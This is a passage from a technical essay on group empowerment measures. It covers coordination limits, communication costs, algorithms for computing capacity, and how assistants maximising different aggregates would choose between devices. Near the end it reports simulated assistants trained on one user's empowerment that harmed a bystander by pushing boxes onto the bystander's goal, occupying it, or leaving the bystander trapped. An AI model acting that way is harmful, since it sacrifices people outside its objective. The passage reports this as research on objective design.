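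Now suppose that one friend picks the place and phones the other, who always follows. The caller has 4 bits and the follower has none. The caller had at most 1 bit under every baseline that fixed the other friend's behaviour in advance, and the extra 3 bits come from the follower's willingness to respond. The friends could also share the decision. For example, if one chooses among four districts and the other chooses among four places within that district, each has 2 bits.

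Joint empowerment is 4 bits in all of these cases. In the usual interpretation of a capacity, the random choice of action stands for a message that the sender is free to choose. This interpretation applies to a pair only if both people know the whole message, which requires one of them to write it and the other to receive it.

### What it costs to talk

Engineers had already worked out how much talking this takes. Willems (1983), in *The discrete memoryless multiple access channel with partially cooperating encoders*, let two senders confer over private links before they transmit. The first can pass C₁₂ bits per step to the second, and the second can pass C₂₁ bits back. If U stands for what both know after conferring, their rates must satisfy

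- R_A ≤ I(A;R|B,U) + C₁₂
- R_B ≤ I(B;R|A,U) + C₂₁
- R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R|U) + C₁₂ + C₂₁
- R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

for some distribution of the form p(u)p(a|u)p(b|u). U plays the same role here as the shared signal C, so I(A,B;R|U) is at most the independent-choice empowerment. The third line then says that the pair's total can't exceed what they achieve without conferring plus the number of bits they exchange. *On the Power of Cooperation* draws the same conclusion from the formula.

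The friends' joint empowerment of 4 bits can be at most the 1.6 bits they get from choosing separately plus the bits they exchange, so they need to exchange at least 2.4 bits per day. They actually need more. Naming one of 15 places takes 3.9 bits, and by Willems's formula 3.66 are enough if the friends plan many days at once. The true minimum is close to 3.66, because a pair that reaches 4 bits fails to meet only one day in 16, so they can't also get the 1.6 bits from choosing separately, which would make them miss each other about half the time.

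If the friends can communicate only 1 bit a day, their joint empowerment can still rise by a full bit, from 1.5 to 2.5 bits. They divide eight of the places into four pairs and use the communication to agree on a pair for the day. Each friend then picks one of the pair's two places with equal probability. Agreeing on one of four pairs would normally take 2 bits, but 1 bit is enough if they use only some of the possible sequences of daily pairs. The limit with 1 bit of communication a day is 2.6 bits.

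Willems also proved that two senders need only one exchange, in which both send at the same time. More rounds with the same total number of bits don't help them. Noorzad and colleagues showed in 2016 that more rounds can help when there are three senders. For instance, if Ann can reach Carl only through Bob, Bob needs a second round to pass on what he heard in the first.

### When a few bits seem to do the work of many

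The earlier results on a cooperation facilitator, a third party that gives a pair a hint, seem to conflict with Willems's limit if we count only the hint. In that example, a hint of little more than log₂ m bits raised the pair's total by about 0.76m. But someone first had to tell the facilitator everything that both people wanted to send, which came to nearly 2m bits.

*Negligible Cooperation* (2019) shows that if each sender can give the facilitator C_in bits per step, the facilitator can raise the total by at most 2C_in, however many bits it returns. The gain therefore never exceeds the total traffic to and from the facilitator. But the facilitator can help while returning few bits, which is useful if the members can easily report to a centre but can barely hear from it.

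Noorzad and colleagues calculated how the facilitator should use its return link in a Gaussian channel like the cart, with each sender's signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise and each sender passing 0.2 bits to the facilitator. When the return link carried much less than 0.2 bits, using it only to steer the senders towards matching actions worked well. As the link approached 0.2 bits, forwarding each sender's message to the other became better, and from 0.2 bits upwards forwarding was optimal.

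These are averages over infinitely many steps. In *Every Bit Counts*, Kosut, Effros and Langberg (2021) studied a finite number of steps, n, with a facilitator that sends a few bits once and then stays silent. A single bit can raise the total by order 1/√n per step, or √n over the whole run. Over 10,000 steps, one bit of help can therefore add roughly 100 bits, multiplied by a constant that depends on the channel. The gain per step approaches zero as n grows, so it doesn't appear in a capacity.

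The earlier result that the total has no jump at zero cooperation applies when messages need only get through reliably on average. If every message must get through reliably, Noorzad and colleagues found some channels where the total jumps as soon as the facilitator can send any information at all.

### Learning from past outcomes

Agents that can't talk to each other can still observe past outcomes. If the channel has no memory, this doesn't increase a single sender's capacity, because seeing past outcomes doesn't improve the next use of the channel. Gaarder and Wolf (1975) showed by example in *The capacity region of a multiple-access discrete memoryless channel can increase* that several senders can gain capacity this way.

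The display that counts switches is one such channel. Suppose two people each have a private message of 1,000 binary digits and set their switches by it, one digit a day. On about 500 days the display reads 0 or 2 and reveals both digits. On the other 500 days it reads 1, and an outside observer can't tell whose switch was on. The two people can, because each knows their own switch. They both know these 500 digits, which the observer lacks, so they can send them as if they were one person, at 1.585 bits a day, which takes about 315 days. They have then sent 2,000 bits in 1,315 days, or 1.52 a day, compared with at most 1.5 if they never look at the display.

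Two agents can't exceed their joint empowerment by watching outcomes, because their actions on any given day still follow some joint distribution. For the exclusive-or light, neither feedback nor coordination increases the total.

How much feedback can help in general is only partly known. *Perfect vs. Independent Feedback in the Multiple-Access Channel* (2023) notes that the upper and lower bounds agree only for particular families of channels. For Gaussian channels, *Feedback can at most double Gaussian multiple access channel capacity* (Thomas, 1987) limited the gain to a factor of 2. *Feedback Gains for Gaussian Massive Multiple-Access Channels* (Kramer, 2021) lowered this limit to about 1.54, which a very large number of senders can approach as closely as they like. For other channels, Thomas's general limit still stands, and it keeps the two friends below 3.2 bits if their only information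 is where they met before.

Agents gain more from watching each other than from watching outcomes. Willems and van der Meulen (1985), in *The discrete memoryless multiple-access channel with cribbing encoders*, worked out the capacity region when one sender learns what the other is sending or about to send, and found that in some situations the pair can do as well as if they cooperated completely. In the example of the two friends, if one can see which way the other is walking before setting off, the pair has 4 bits without a phone, because the first friend's route is also the message. This requires one friend to go first and the other to be able to see the route.

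### Signalling through the world

Often the members can't see each other and have no separate communication channel, so they must leave signals in the same world they are trying to influence. Ants do this when they pick up and drop objects, and biologists call it stigmergy. Signaling this way takes actions, and Capdepuy and colleagues expected that agents would have to divide the available bandwidth between coordinating and everything else. They left the problem open.

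Suppose the friends have a noticeboard, and writing on it takes a day on which they can't meet. Only where they meet, if they do, counts as the outcome. If one friend writes the next day's meeting place every other day, the friends make one 4-bit choice every two days, or 2 bits a day. If the friend writes plans for six days at once, they make 24 bits of choices in seven days, or 3.43 bits a day. How much capacity signalling uses up depends on how much information one action can store in the world and how long it stays there. Joint empowerment over the same week is 28 bits, because the definition lets the friends fix a joint sequence of actions for all seven days before they start.

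The list of outcomes needs to be chosen carefully in such a case. If it also includes what is written on the board, writing the plan counts as 24 bits of influence even if nobody reads it.

| What the friends have | Bits per day |
|---|---|
| No plan, and each picks evenly among the 15 places | 0.61 |
| A plan made beforehand, and no contact | between 1.5 and 1.6 |
| A plan, and news of where they met before | less than 3.2 |
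| 1 bit of talk a day | between 2.5 and 2.6 |
| A noticeboard, with one day a week for writing | 3.43 |
| 3.66 bits of talk a day | 4 |
| One friend sees where the other is going | 4 |

Some tasks need hardly any signalling. In *Two Agents Acting as One*, Harder, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) simulated two agents that had to reach a pair of adjacent cells in the centre of small grids as fast as possible without blocking each other. In one version a single controller chose both agents' moves, and in the other each agent had its own controller. Unlike a single controller, separate controllers can match their actions only through what both take in from the world, so the mutual information between the two agents' actions can't exceed the amount of information taken in by whichever agent takes in less.

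Even so, the separate controllers did as well as the single one once the agents could process enough information about the grid. The single controller was better only when this information was scarce, which it made up for by synchronising the two agents' moves.

This doesn't carry over to joint empowerment, for two reasons. First, both agents saw the whole grid, and in training each had an exact prediction of the other's behaviour, so their plan was already common knowledge. Second, the task had only one goal, so anyone who could see the grid could work out where both agents ought to go. Joint empowerment is about being able to reach any of the possible outcomes, and the choice among them isn't visible in the world until someone makes it, just as a map of the town doesn't show which of 15 places a friend has in mind today.

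If the members also see different parts of the world, even finding a good plan becomes very hard. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two agents with separate observations, over a limited number of steps, is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. A single agent that sees the full state avoids this difficulty because it can work backwards from the last step and choose the best action for each state separately.

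When each member has its own observations, one member's best action depends on how the other will respond to events the first can't see, so they have to choose whole plans together. Suppose each member has two actions and sees one of two signals after each step. Over five steps, a plan must specify an action for each of 31 possible histories, which gives 2³¹ plans per member and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans.

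### What joint empowerment assumes about agreement

Even with perfect communication, the members still have to be willing to follow the plan. Joint empowerment does not account for this, because it counts any outcome that some combination of actions leads to. If the two keyholders of a lock would never help each other open it, their joint empowerment is still 1 bit, the same as for two colleagues who open it together every morning.

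In Cohen's room, where only one of ten people can leave, the group has 11 possible outcomes and 3.46 bits of joint empowerment. Ten of those outcomes need nine people to stay behind while one walks out. Suppose everyone wants to leave, trying has no downside, and chance decides who gets through if several people rush for the door. Each person then does better by rushing, whatever the others do, so nobody will keep to a plan that tells them to wait. The only plan everyone would keep to is for all ten to rush, which leaves the result to chance. If we count only such plans, the group has 0 bits.

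Game theorists call a shared signal a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from the action it suggests to them. One could define a group's empowerment by maximising only over such signals. For the two friends, this would change little as long as they want to meet, because neither gains by going elsewhere when the other is expected at the museum. But this definition requires specifying what everyone wants, and Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment for cases where nobody has done that.

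Independent-choice empowerment rules out signals between agents when they act, but it still assumes some agreement beforehand. The friends get 1.5 bits without contact only if they have already settled on the same two places. Strangers who want to meet but have no reason to prefer one place to another get 0.61 bits. The two people at the crane also have to agree beforehand who stands on the pedal.

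### Reaching an outcome and forcing it

A stricter test is whether a group can force an outcome, in the sense of Pauly's alpha-effectivity. The two tests differ in a single quantifier:

- The group can reach an outcome if some plan of the group and some behaviour of the outsiders lead to it.
- The group can force an outcome if some plan of the group leads to it for every behaviour of the outsiders.

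The two people with a lamp each can reach all four combinations of on and off while the power is on. But their caretaker can cut the power to both rooms, so the only thing they can guarantee is darkness, in either room or both, by leaving the switches off. Their 2 bits of joint empowerment therefore depend on the caretaker leaving the power on.

The two tests sometimes agree. If three people choose between two films by majority vote, any two of them can guarantee either film by both voting for it. The pair's joint empowerment is 1 bit whatever we assume about the third person's vote, so we don't need to justify a choice of baseline.

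Looking at what agents can force also avoids the double counting that makes the sum of individual empowerments too large. Two groups with no members in common can't force incompatible results, because both would have to happen at once. In Pauly's logic, if one such group can force X and the other can force Y, together they can force both. If two people each have a remote control for the same radio, neither can force a station, because the other may press a different button.

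Forcing still assumes that the coalition's members cooperate, though it no longer assumes this of outsiders. In Pauly's definition, the members carry out a shared plan, and the definition leaves out how they agree on it or tell each other about it. Two friends without phones can therefore force a meeting at any of the 15 places, because for each place some pair of actions leads them to meet there.

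### Is it enough that empowerment measures potential?

A natural reply is that empowerment measures what is possible, and that the maximising behaviour is, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, "not a model of what the human will do." On this view, a group that never coordinates could still reach the outcomes that coordination would bring.

The reply works for a single person because the person could use the key by deciding to. Similarly, we can ask whether an outcome would follow if every member of a group wanted it and tried. The two hostile keyholders pass this test, because if both wanted the lock open, both would press and it would open. Their unwillingness is like that of the person who leaves the key in a drawer, and it seems right that joint empowerment ignores it.

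The friends without phones fail the test. Both want to meet and both try, but they often miss each other because neither knows what the other will choose. Single-agent empowerment does count a lack of information as a loss. The person who doesn't know whether the wires behind the panel are crossed has 0 bits, even though on any given day one of the two buttons would turn the lamp green. In both cases the right action exists and the people merely don't know it. If ignorance of the wiring lowers a person's empowerment, ignorance of a friend's choice should lower a pair's, but joint empowerment doesn't count that loss.

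Cohen's room is a harder case because the test doesn't give a clear answer. The ten people would have to want the same person to leave, and each of them wants to be that person. Whether the group could send out number seven depends on whether we think of the ten as a body that can bind its members, such as a ship's crew under orders, or as ten people who happen to share a room, and the formula is the same for both.

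So the appeal to potential justifies ignoring a lack of will better than it justifies ignoring a lack of communication. A lack of communication can be accounted for by restricting the maximum to what the members' actual links allow, as Willems's formula does. The restricted maximum also reflects changes that do not affect joint empowerment. When the two friends, who had no way to find each other, get a phone, their joint empowerment stays at 4 bits, while the restricted maximum rises from less than 1.6 bits to 4.

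## Computing and estimating joint empowerment

Joint empowerment ignores the effort of coordinating, which makes it easier to compute than empowerment for agents who choose separately. The definition treats the group as one agent whose actions are everyone's combined actions, so any method for finding the capacity of an ordinary channel will work. Capdepuy and colleagues used the standard one, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds on the Capacity* (2023) reports that it converges rapidly to the capacity of any memoryless channel with finitely many inputs and outputs.

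### Blahut–Arimoto on the two-switch display

For two people, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a distribution that gives every pair of actions some probability.
2. For each outcome r, use the current distribution to work out q(a,b|r), the probability that each pair of actions was behind it.
3. Give each pair the weight 2^w, where w is the average of log₂ q(a,b|r) over the outcomes that the pair produces. Divide the weights by their total to get a new distribution.
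4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the distribution stops changing.

For the display that counts switches, with all four pairs equally likely at the start, one round looks like this:

| Switches | Reading | Starting probability | q, given that reading | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| only the first on | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| only the second on | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
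| both on | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |

The weights are 1, ½, ½ and 1, which add up to 3. After one round the three readings are equally likely, and the pair's joint empowerment reaches its full 1.585 bits. One round is enough in any world without noise, because it makes all the reachable outcomes equally likely.

Noise slows the algorithm down. In the vote on two films, where a coin settles a split vote, the mutual information in bits equals the probability that the two people agree. Each round doubles the odds of agreement, so the information rises from 0.5 bits to 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89 in the first three rounds and is 0.999 after ten, approaching 1 bit but never reaching it.

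The algorithm improves, or at least never worsens, a single quantity:

Σ p(a,b) p(r|a,b) log₂ [q(a,b|r) / p(a,b)], summed over all a, b and r

Step 2 finds the best q for the current p, which makes this quantity equal to the mutual information. Step 3 finds the best p for that q.

There is also a simple test for when to stop. For each pair of actions, compute

D(a,b) = Σ p(r|a,b) log₂ [p(r|a,b) / p(r)], summed over r

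where p(r) is how often outcome r occurs under the current distribution. The average of D over the pairs is the current mutual information, and the largest D is an upper limit on the capacity. At the start, the display has an average of 1.5 bits and a maximum of 2. After one round both are 1.585, which proves that the answer is exact.

### Why independent choice is harder

Suppose a group chooses between two behaviours each day by a coin flip that all its members see. The group then transmits the average of what the two behaviours transmit separately, plus whatever the outcome of its actions reveals about the coin. That extra amount is never negative, so a mixture of two behaviours transmits at least as much as the two do on average. This makes the information transmitted a concave function of the group's behaviour. A concave function has no lower peak where a search can get stuck, so a method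 that keeps improving ends up at the maximum.

Independent choice loses this guarantee because a mixture of two independent behaviours is usually not independent. If two people both press when a shared coin lands heads and neither presses when it lands tails, their choices are independent given either result but coordinated overall. Averaging each person's own pressing rate doesn't restore the guarantee either. At the exclusive-or light, the pair has 1 bit if either person presses half the time and the other never presses. The average of these two arrangements has each person pressing a quarter of the time, so the light is on three days in eight and the pair has only 0.95 bits.

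The two friends without phones have 1.5 bits if each picks evenly between the same two places. If each picks evenly among the same three, they have 1.45 bits, and every small change to either or both habits lowers the total. A search that makes only small improvements would stop at this local maximum.

Rezaeian and Grant (2004) published an algorithm for independent choice in *Computation of total capacity for discrete memoryless multiple-access channels*, and Capdepuy and colleagues used it in their survey of small channels. Yun, Nam and colleagues (2023) describe a version of Blahut–Arimoto for two independent senders in *Nonlocal and quantum advantages in network coding for multiple access channels*. It reweights each person's actions by how informative they are, averaged over what the other person currently does. If the friends start by choosing evenly among all 15 places, every place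 is equally informative, so the weights never change and the pair stays at 0.61 bits.

Yun and colleagues start from random distributions, which avoids that trap. But they warn that the algorithm may still miss the true maximum for some channels, and they checked their results with an extensive numerical search. Capdepuy and colleagues never saw a coordination gain of more than double in their survey. Missing the maximum wouldn't overturn that finding, because it would make the independent figure too low and the gain too high.

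The difficulty is partly inherent to the problem. In *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels*, Leditzky, Alhejji and colleagues (2019) proved that it is NP-hard to decide which rates two independent senders can achieve, so a fast general method would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a channel. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and m conditions on three variables each. One sender names a condition and proposes values that satisfy it, and the other names a variable and proposes a value for it. If their proposals don't conflict, the outcome shows the condition and the variable. Otherwise it shows a random condition and variable.

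If the puzzle has a solution, both people can memorise it and never conflict, so they transmit log₂ m + log₂ n bits. If it has none, they transmit less, but the difference may be only on the order of 1/n³. Computing independent-choice empowerment that precisely is therefore enough to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

Rougher answers are easier to compute. Seshadri and colleagues give an algorithm for two senders that reaches any fixed precision in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. If one sender has only two actions, the time is polynomial. That sender's behaviour is then described by the probability of choosing one of the actions, and for each probability, finding the other sender's best response is a concave problem. The algorithm tries a range of probabilities and uses a limit on how fast entropy can change to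 rule out a higher peak between the values it tried.

Joint empowerment is an upper limit on the empowerment of agents who choose independently, but it can be far too high to be useful, as the example of the friends with 1,000 meeting places showed. Seshadri and colleagues derive a tighter limit for channels built from guessing games, based on how often the players can win. Their limit is never below log₂(d − 1), where d is the number of different questions the pair can face. For their game with ten numbers, d is 100 and the limit is 6.63 bits, barely below the joint empowerment of 6.64 bits, while the true value is under 1.6 bits.

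### How the problem grows

An agent with four moves has 4³ = 64 action sequences over three steps, if we count them as Jung and colleagues do. Five such agents have 64⁵ = 1,073,741,824 joint action sequences. Storing one probability for each takes about 8.6 gigabytes, not including the table of their outcomes. A sixth agent multiplies the number of joint sequences by 64.

Without noise, we can skip this list and count the distinct outcomes. Suppose the five agents are far apart on an open grid, and each must move in one of four directions at every step. They can be in 4⁵ = 1,024 arrangements after one step, 9⁵ = 59,049 after two, and 16⁵ = 1,048,576 after three, so their three-step joint empowerment is log₂ 1,048,576 = 20 bits. Many sequences lead to the same arrangement, so a program that merges duplicates after each step has to try only about 61.5 million joint moves. With noise, counting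 outcomes is not enough, because we also need to know how the possible outcomes of different sequences overlap.

Continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, can't be listed. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, judged that Blahut–Arimoto with random sampling needed too much computation for a robot to use while operating. They assumed that each action leads to a Gaussian spread of next states, so they could replace most of the sampling with formulas. A simulated pendulum had the highest empowerment when upright and at rest. Their method covers a single agent.

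### Repeated water-filling

Shah and colleagues extend the Gaussian approach to many agents. They search for an equilibrium in three stages:

1. Simulate the system with nobody acting, and work out how much a small change in each agent's controls would shift each agent's future state. This replaces the real dynamics with a linear approximation.
2. For each agent, count the sensor's noise and the effects of everyone else's actions together as noise. Then find the agent's best distribution of effort by water-filling.
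3. Go through the agents again and again, because each change alters the noise for the others, until no agent's distribution changes any more.

Water-filling is the standard way to divide a limited effort among several channels with Gaussian noise. It treats the channels as sections of a tank with an uneven floor, where the height of the floor in each section is the noise in that channel. The effort fills the tank like water, and the depth in each section is the effort that channel gets. If the noise levels are 1 and 3 and there are 4 units of effort, the water settles at level 4, so the quieter channel gets 3 units and the noisier one gets 1. With only 1 unit of effort, the quieter channel gets all of it.

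Suppose two people can each push either of two carts, both can see both carts, and the floor jolts each cart with noise 1. Each person has 2 units of effort. If the first pushes only the left cart, the second faces noise of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, so the second pushes only the right cart. Neither then has a reason to change, and each has 0.79 bits of empowerment. If both instead start by dividing their effort equally, each faces noise of 2 on both carts. Again neither has a reason to change, but each has only 0.58 bits. The result can therefore depend on where the calculation starts, and the conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium can't hold here.

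These individual figures sum to 1.58 bits in one case and 1.17 in the other, although the two people together transmit 1.58 bits in both. If they coordinated their pushes, their joint empowerment would be 2.32 bits. The average empowerment that Shah and colleagues report for a flock therefore doesn't show how much the flock can do as a whole.

The same linear model could give group figures, though. In 2004, Wei Yu and colleagues designed repeated water-filling for several senders with a single receiver, where it finds the total for agents that choose independently. Finding this total is a concave problem when the channel is linear and the noise is Gaussian, so it is much easier than in the example of the two friends.

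The computation the method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, since every agent can affect every other, whereas the number of joint action sequences grows exponentially. A flock can need even less computation because agents mainly affect those close to them. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly 125 agents affected one another and found the effect about 700 times weaker at medium range than at close range. Only about a tenth of the pairs were in the closest group.

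### Two pendulums and a flock

Shah and colleagues joined two pendulums with a tendon and varied the maximum torque of each. Each pendulum acted to increase its own empowerment over a 1.3-second horizon. When one was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, and the tendon held the weaker one back. When they were about equally strong, both could rise together, although each then generally had less empowerment than in states where one dominated. When their maximum torque was below about 0.5, neither got upright.

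They then made the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum got upright over a much larger range of torques than when both agents were selfish. The stronger the right-hand agent, the less torque the left-hand agent needed.

The flock consisted of 125 agents moving at constant speed, each tending to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours. When the agents did nothing else, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily because an agent surrounded by aligned neighbours has little control over its own heading. When each agent also steered to increase its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

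In another run with 100 agents, 99 steered to increase the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The followers lined up with one another, the leader moved against them, and its empowerment rose.

These results depend on what the agents sense, and here each agent sensed only its own heading. Shah and colleagues contrast the results with a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction.

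### Estimating influence from records

Often there is no model of the world to put into these algorithms, only a record of what people did and what happened next. Effective empowerment can be estimated from such a record, but comparing a group with its members is then risky. Without assuming that people choose independently, the chain rule gives the gap between the pair's mutual information with the outcome and the sum of each person's own:

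pair's figure − sum of individual figures = I(A;B|R) − I(A;B)

The last term, I(A;B), measures how much knowing one person's action tells you about the other's before the outcome is known. It was zero in the two-sided rule because the people chose independently. When people coordinate, it lowers their joint empowerment relative to the sum of their individual empowerments.

Suppose two people always press their buttons at the same moment, on half of all days, and a lamp lights on exactly those days. Each person seems to have 1 bit of empowerment, and so does the pair. But the record would be the same if the lamp needed both buttons, if either button were enough, or if one button were disconnected. In the last case, the mutual information between the disconnected button and the lamp would still be 1 bit, even though pressing that button has no effect.

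Measuring each person's influence given the other's action removes the double counting, as Capdepuy and colleagues note, but here it overcorrects and gives each person 0 bits, because the record contains no days on which only one person pressed. If the people sometimes acted separately, or an experimenter asked them to, a few such days would be enough to work out the wiring of a lamp without faults. We could then compute any of the empowerments from it.

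A short record has the opposite effect and makes groups look too capable. Suppose five people each have four actions, there are 16 possible outcomes, and no one's actions affect the outcome. With 100,000 observations, the simplest estimate still gives the group about 0.11 bits on average, because chance patterns across the 1,024 combinations of actions look like influence. Each person alone gets only about 0.0003 bits. Subtracting the sum of the individual figures from the group's figure would therefore show a surplus, although the true surplus is zero.

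### Synergy and redundancy

In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed splitting the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts, a method called partial information decomposition. Each source has unique information that the other lacks. Redundant information is available from either source, and synergistic information only from both together. The three quantities that we can measure are sums of these parts:

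- I(A;R) = unique to A + redundant
- I(B;R) = unique to B + redundant
- I(A,B;R) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Subtracting the first two from the third leaves synergy minus redundancy. A positive difference means that synergy exceeds redundancy, but it doesn't determine the size of either, because three measurements can't determine four unknowns.

For example, the two people in separate rooms have 1 bit each and 2 bits together, with no synergy or redundancy. In a second case, each person has two buttons. They always press their first buttons together, which turns a lamp on, and press their second buttons independently, which controls an exclusive-or light. If they press each button half the time, each person's actions still carry 1 bit, about the lamp, and the pair's actions still carry 2 bits. But there is now 1 bit of redundancy, from the lamp, and 1 bit of synergy,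 from the exclusive-or light.

Separating redundancy from synergy requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several that disagree. At the lock, if each person presses independently half the time, each person's action carries 0.31 bits and the pair's actions carry 0.81, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits. Williams and Beer's measure gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 of synergy. A stricter definition, which counts as redundant only what the two actions have in common, gives no redundancy and 0.19 bits of synergy. The decomposition also grows quickly with group size, from 18 terms for three people to 7,579 for five.

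## What an AI system does when told to maximise each version

The measures of group empowerment rank situations differently, so an assistant trained to raise one may do something that an assistant trained to raise another would avoid.

### One choice, four objectives

Suppose an assistant can install one of three devices for two people:

- Option X gives each person a private switch for their own lamp.
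- Option Y is a machine with seven settings plus "off". Each person has seven buttons, one per setting. The machine runs at a setting only if both people press the button for it, and otherwise stays off.
- Option Z is a machine with eight settings and one control panel, which only the first person can reach.

The table gives four scores for each option, in bits. The sum adds each person's empowerment, calculated with the other person idle. The last row applies a formula from Heitzig and Potham, −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂)), to the same individual figures, I₁ and I₂. This aggregate is inequality-averse, meaning an extra bit raises it more if it goes to the person who has less.

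| Objective | X: private switches | Y: matching buttons | Z: one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual figures | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Independent-choice empowerment | 2 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 3 |
| Joint empowerment | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Inequality-averse aggregate | 0 | −1 | −0.17 |

An assistant that maximises the sum or independent-choice empowerment installs Z, which leaves the second person with nothing. One that maximises joint empowerment has no reason to prefer Y to Z. If Y had an eighth setting, it would have nine outcomes and 3.17 bits of joint empowerment, so the assistant would install it, even though two people who can't talk to each other could hardly ever get it to run. Only an assistant that maximises the aggregate installs X, because the other three scores don't change when a bit moves from one person to the other.

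Adding bits multiplies options, so if the two people have K₁ and K₂ options, an assistant that maximises the sum maximises K₁ × K₂. It chooses Z because 8 × 1 is more than 2 × 2. The sum does favour equality to some extent, since eight options split four and four give a product of 16, while seven and one give 7. But doubling one person's options fully offsets halving the other's.

The aggregate is −log₂(1/K₁ + 1/K₂), so the assistant maximises it by minimising 1/K₁ + 1/K₂. This sum is 1 for X. For Z it is more than 1 however many settings the machine has, because the second person's single option already contributes 1. The assistant therefore chooses X over Z.

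The comparison between X and Y depends on the baseline. If each person knows which button the other is pressing, each can choose between that setting and "off" in option Y, so each has 1 bit and X and Y tie on the aggregate. An assistant that maximises the sum still installs Z.

### Maximising a sum in a grid world

Yang and colleagues tested the sum on simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal cell, earn a point on arrival and receive a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can push boxes. In some versions it can also pull them, move any box from a distance, or freeze the bystander for three steps.

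In the main experiments, assistants trained only on the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stayed on the goal cell for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander shut in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so opening the corner had no value for the user.

Preliminary tests used 110 further layouts, in which a person has to pick up a key before a goal earns a point. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment lowered the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In those 106 layouts, an assistant trained on the sum, which the paper calls joint empowerment, raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of cases and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more points, and the user earned significantly fewer.

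Yang and colleagues see a trade-off here between the user's reward and the bystander's empowerment. They add that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for the user may be better aligned with society's values. The result is plausible, but we can learn little from it about joint empowerment as a capacity, because no assistant in the study maximised a joint capacity.

The experiment also measures something narrower than the formula defines. In theory, each person's figure is the information that a three-step sequence of actions carries about the whole state. The published algorithm varies only the person's first move, lets everyone move at random after that, and records only where that person ends up. Holding the key therefore doesn't raise anyone's figure unless it changes where they can walk. The algorithm would also miss anything the two people could only do together, such as moving a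 heavy box, if that didn't affect where either could stand.

An assistant that maximises the sum avoids reducing the bystander's empowerment only when the bystander would lose more than the user would gain. Suppose the user has 1 bit of empowerment and the bystander 0.4, and moving a box would give the user 1.5 bits and the bystander none. Moving the box raises the sum from 1.4 to 1.5 but lowers the aggregate from −0.33 to −0.44, so an assistant that maximises the sum moves it and one that maximises the aggregate does not.

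The sum of transfer empowerments that van der Heiden and colleagues used in 2020 is only a distant precursor of this objective. A closer one is coupled empowerment maximisation, which Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton proposed in 2016 for companion characters in computer games. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, the method combines the companion's empowerment, the player's, and a transfer term between them. That may suit a game, where a companion that can't do anything is a poor companion. Including the machine's own empowerment is riskier for an assistant with real power, because if the total gives the machine equal weight, eight new options for the machine count as much as eight new options for a person.

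### Adding up only what individuals can attain

Heitzig and Potham apply their aggregate to a different individual figure, which depends on goals. They compute it in three steps:

1. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would reach it if they pursued it, discounted for delay.
2. The person's power is I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all their possible goals. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably.
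3. The aggregate is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people. The larger ξ is, the more the people with the least power count. The table above uses ξ = 1.

The robot also has to account for later times and uncertain futures, and it uses similar formulas to do so. It then favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has errors.

Under Heitzig and Potham's "individualism" axiom, the aggregate depends only on the individual powers. Each power is calculated by averaging the others' behaviour over their possible goals.

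The lock opens only if two people both press their buttons, and each may want it open or shut. Someone who wants it shut can leave the button alone, so C is 1. Someone who wants it open presses and succeeds if the other person also wants it open, which happens half the time, so C is ½. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, each person's power is log₂(1 + ¼), or 0.32 bits. This equals each person's capacity when the other presses at random half the time, but only by coincidence. If the other pressed nine times in ten, the power would be 0.86 bits and the capacity 0.76. Heitzig and Potham require some discounting, but if a goal reached one step later counts for 0.99, the power drops only to 0.29 bits.

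If the assistant instead gave one person sole control of the lock, that person would have 1 bit. The other would face an open or shut lock at random and have log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. Power can be negative in this measure because unreliable outcomes count for less than their probability. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry, since someone who chooses freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits and someone who gets one of them at random has −log₂ k. The aggregate is −0.68 for the shared lock and −1.32 for sole control, so the assistant leaves the lock shared, even though joint empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

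An assistant that maximises the full measure doesn't always choose private switches. Suppose each person's possible goals are complete outcomes, such as "my lamp on and the other lamp off". In option X, each of the four goals has a probability of ½, because each person can't control the other lamp, so each person has 0 bits. In option Y, each person can be sure of "off" and has a one-in-eight chance of any given setting, which gives 0.15 bits. In option Z, the person at the panel has 3 bits and the other has −3. The aggregates are −1 for X, −0.85 for Y and −3.02 for Z, so the assistant chooses Y and installs the machine that runs only when both people press the same button.

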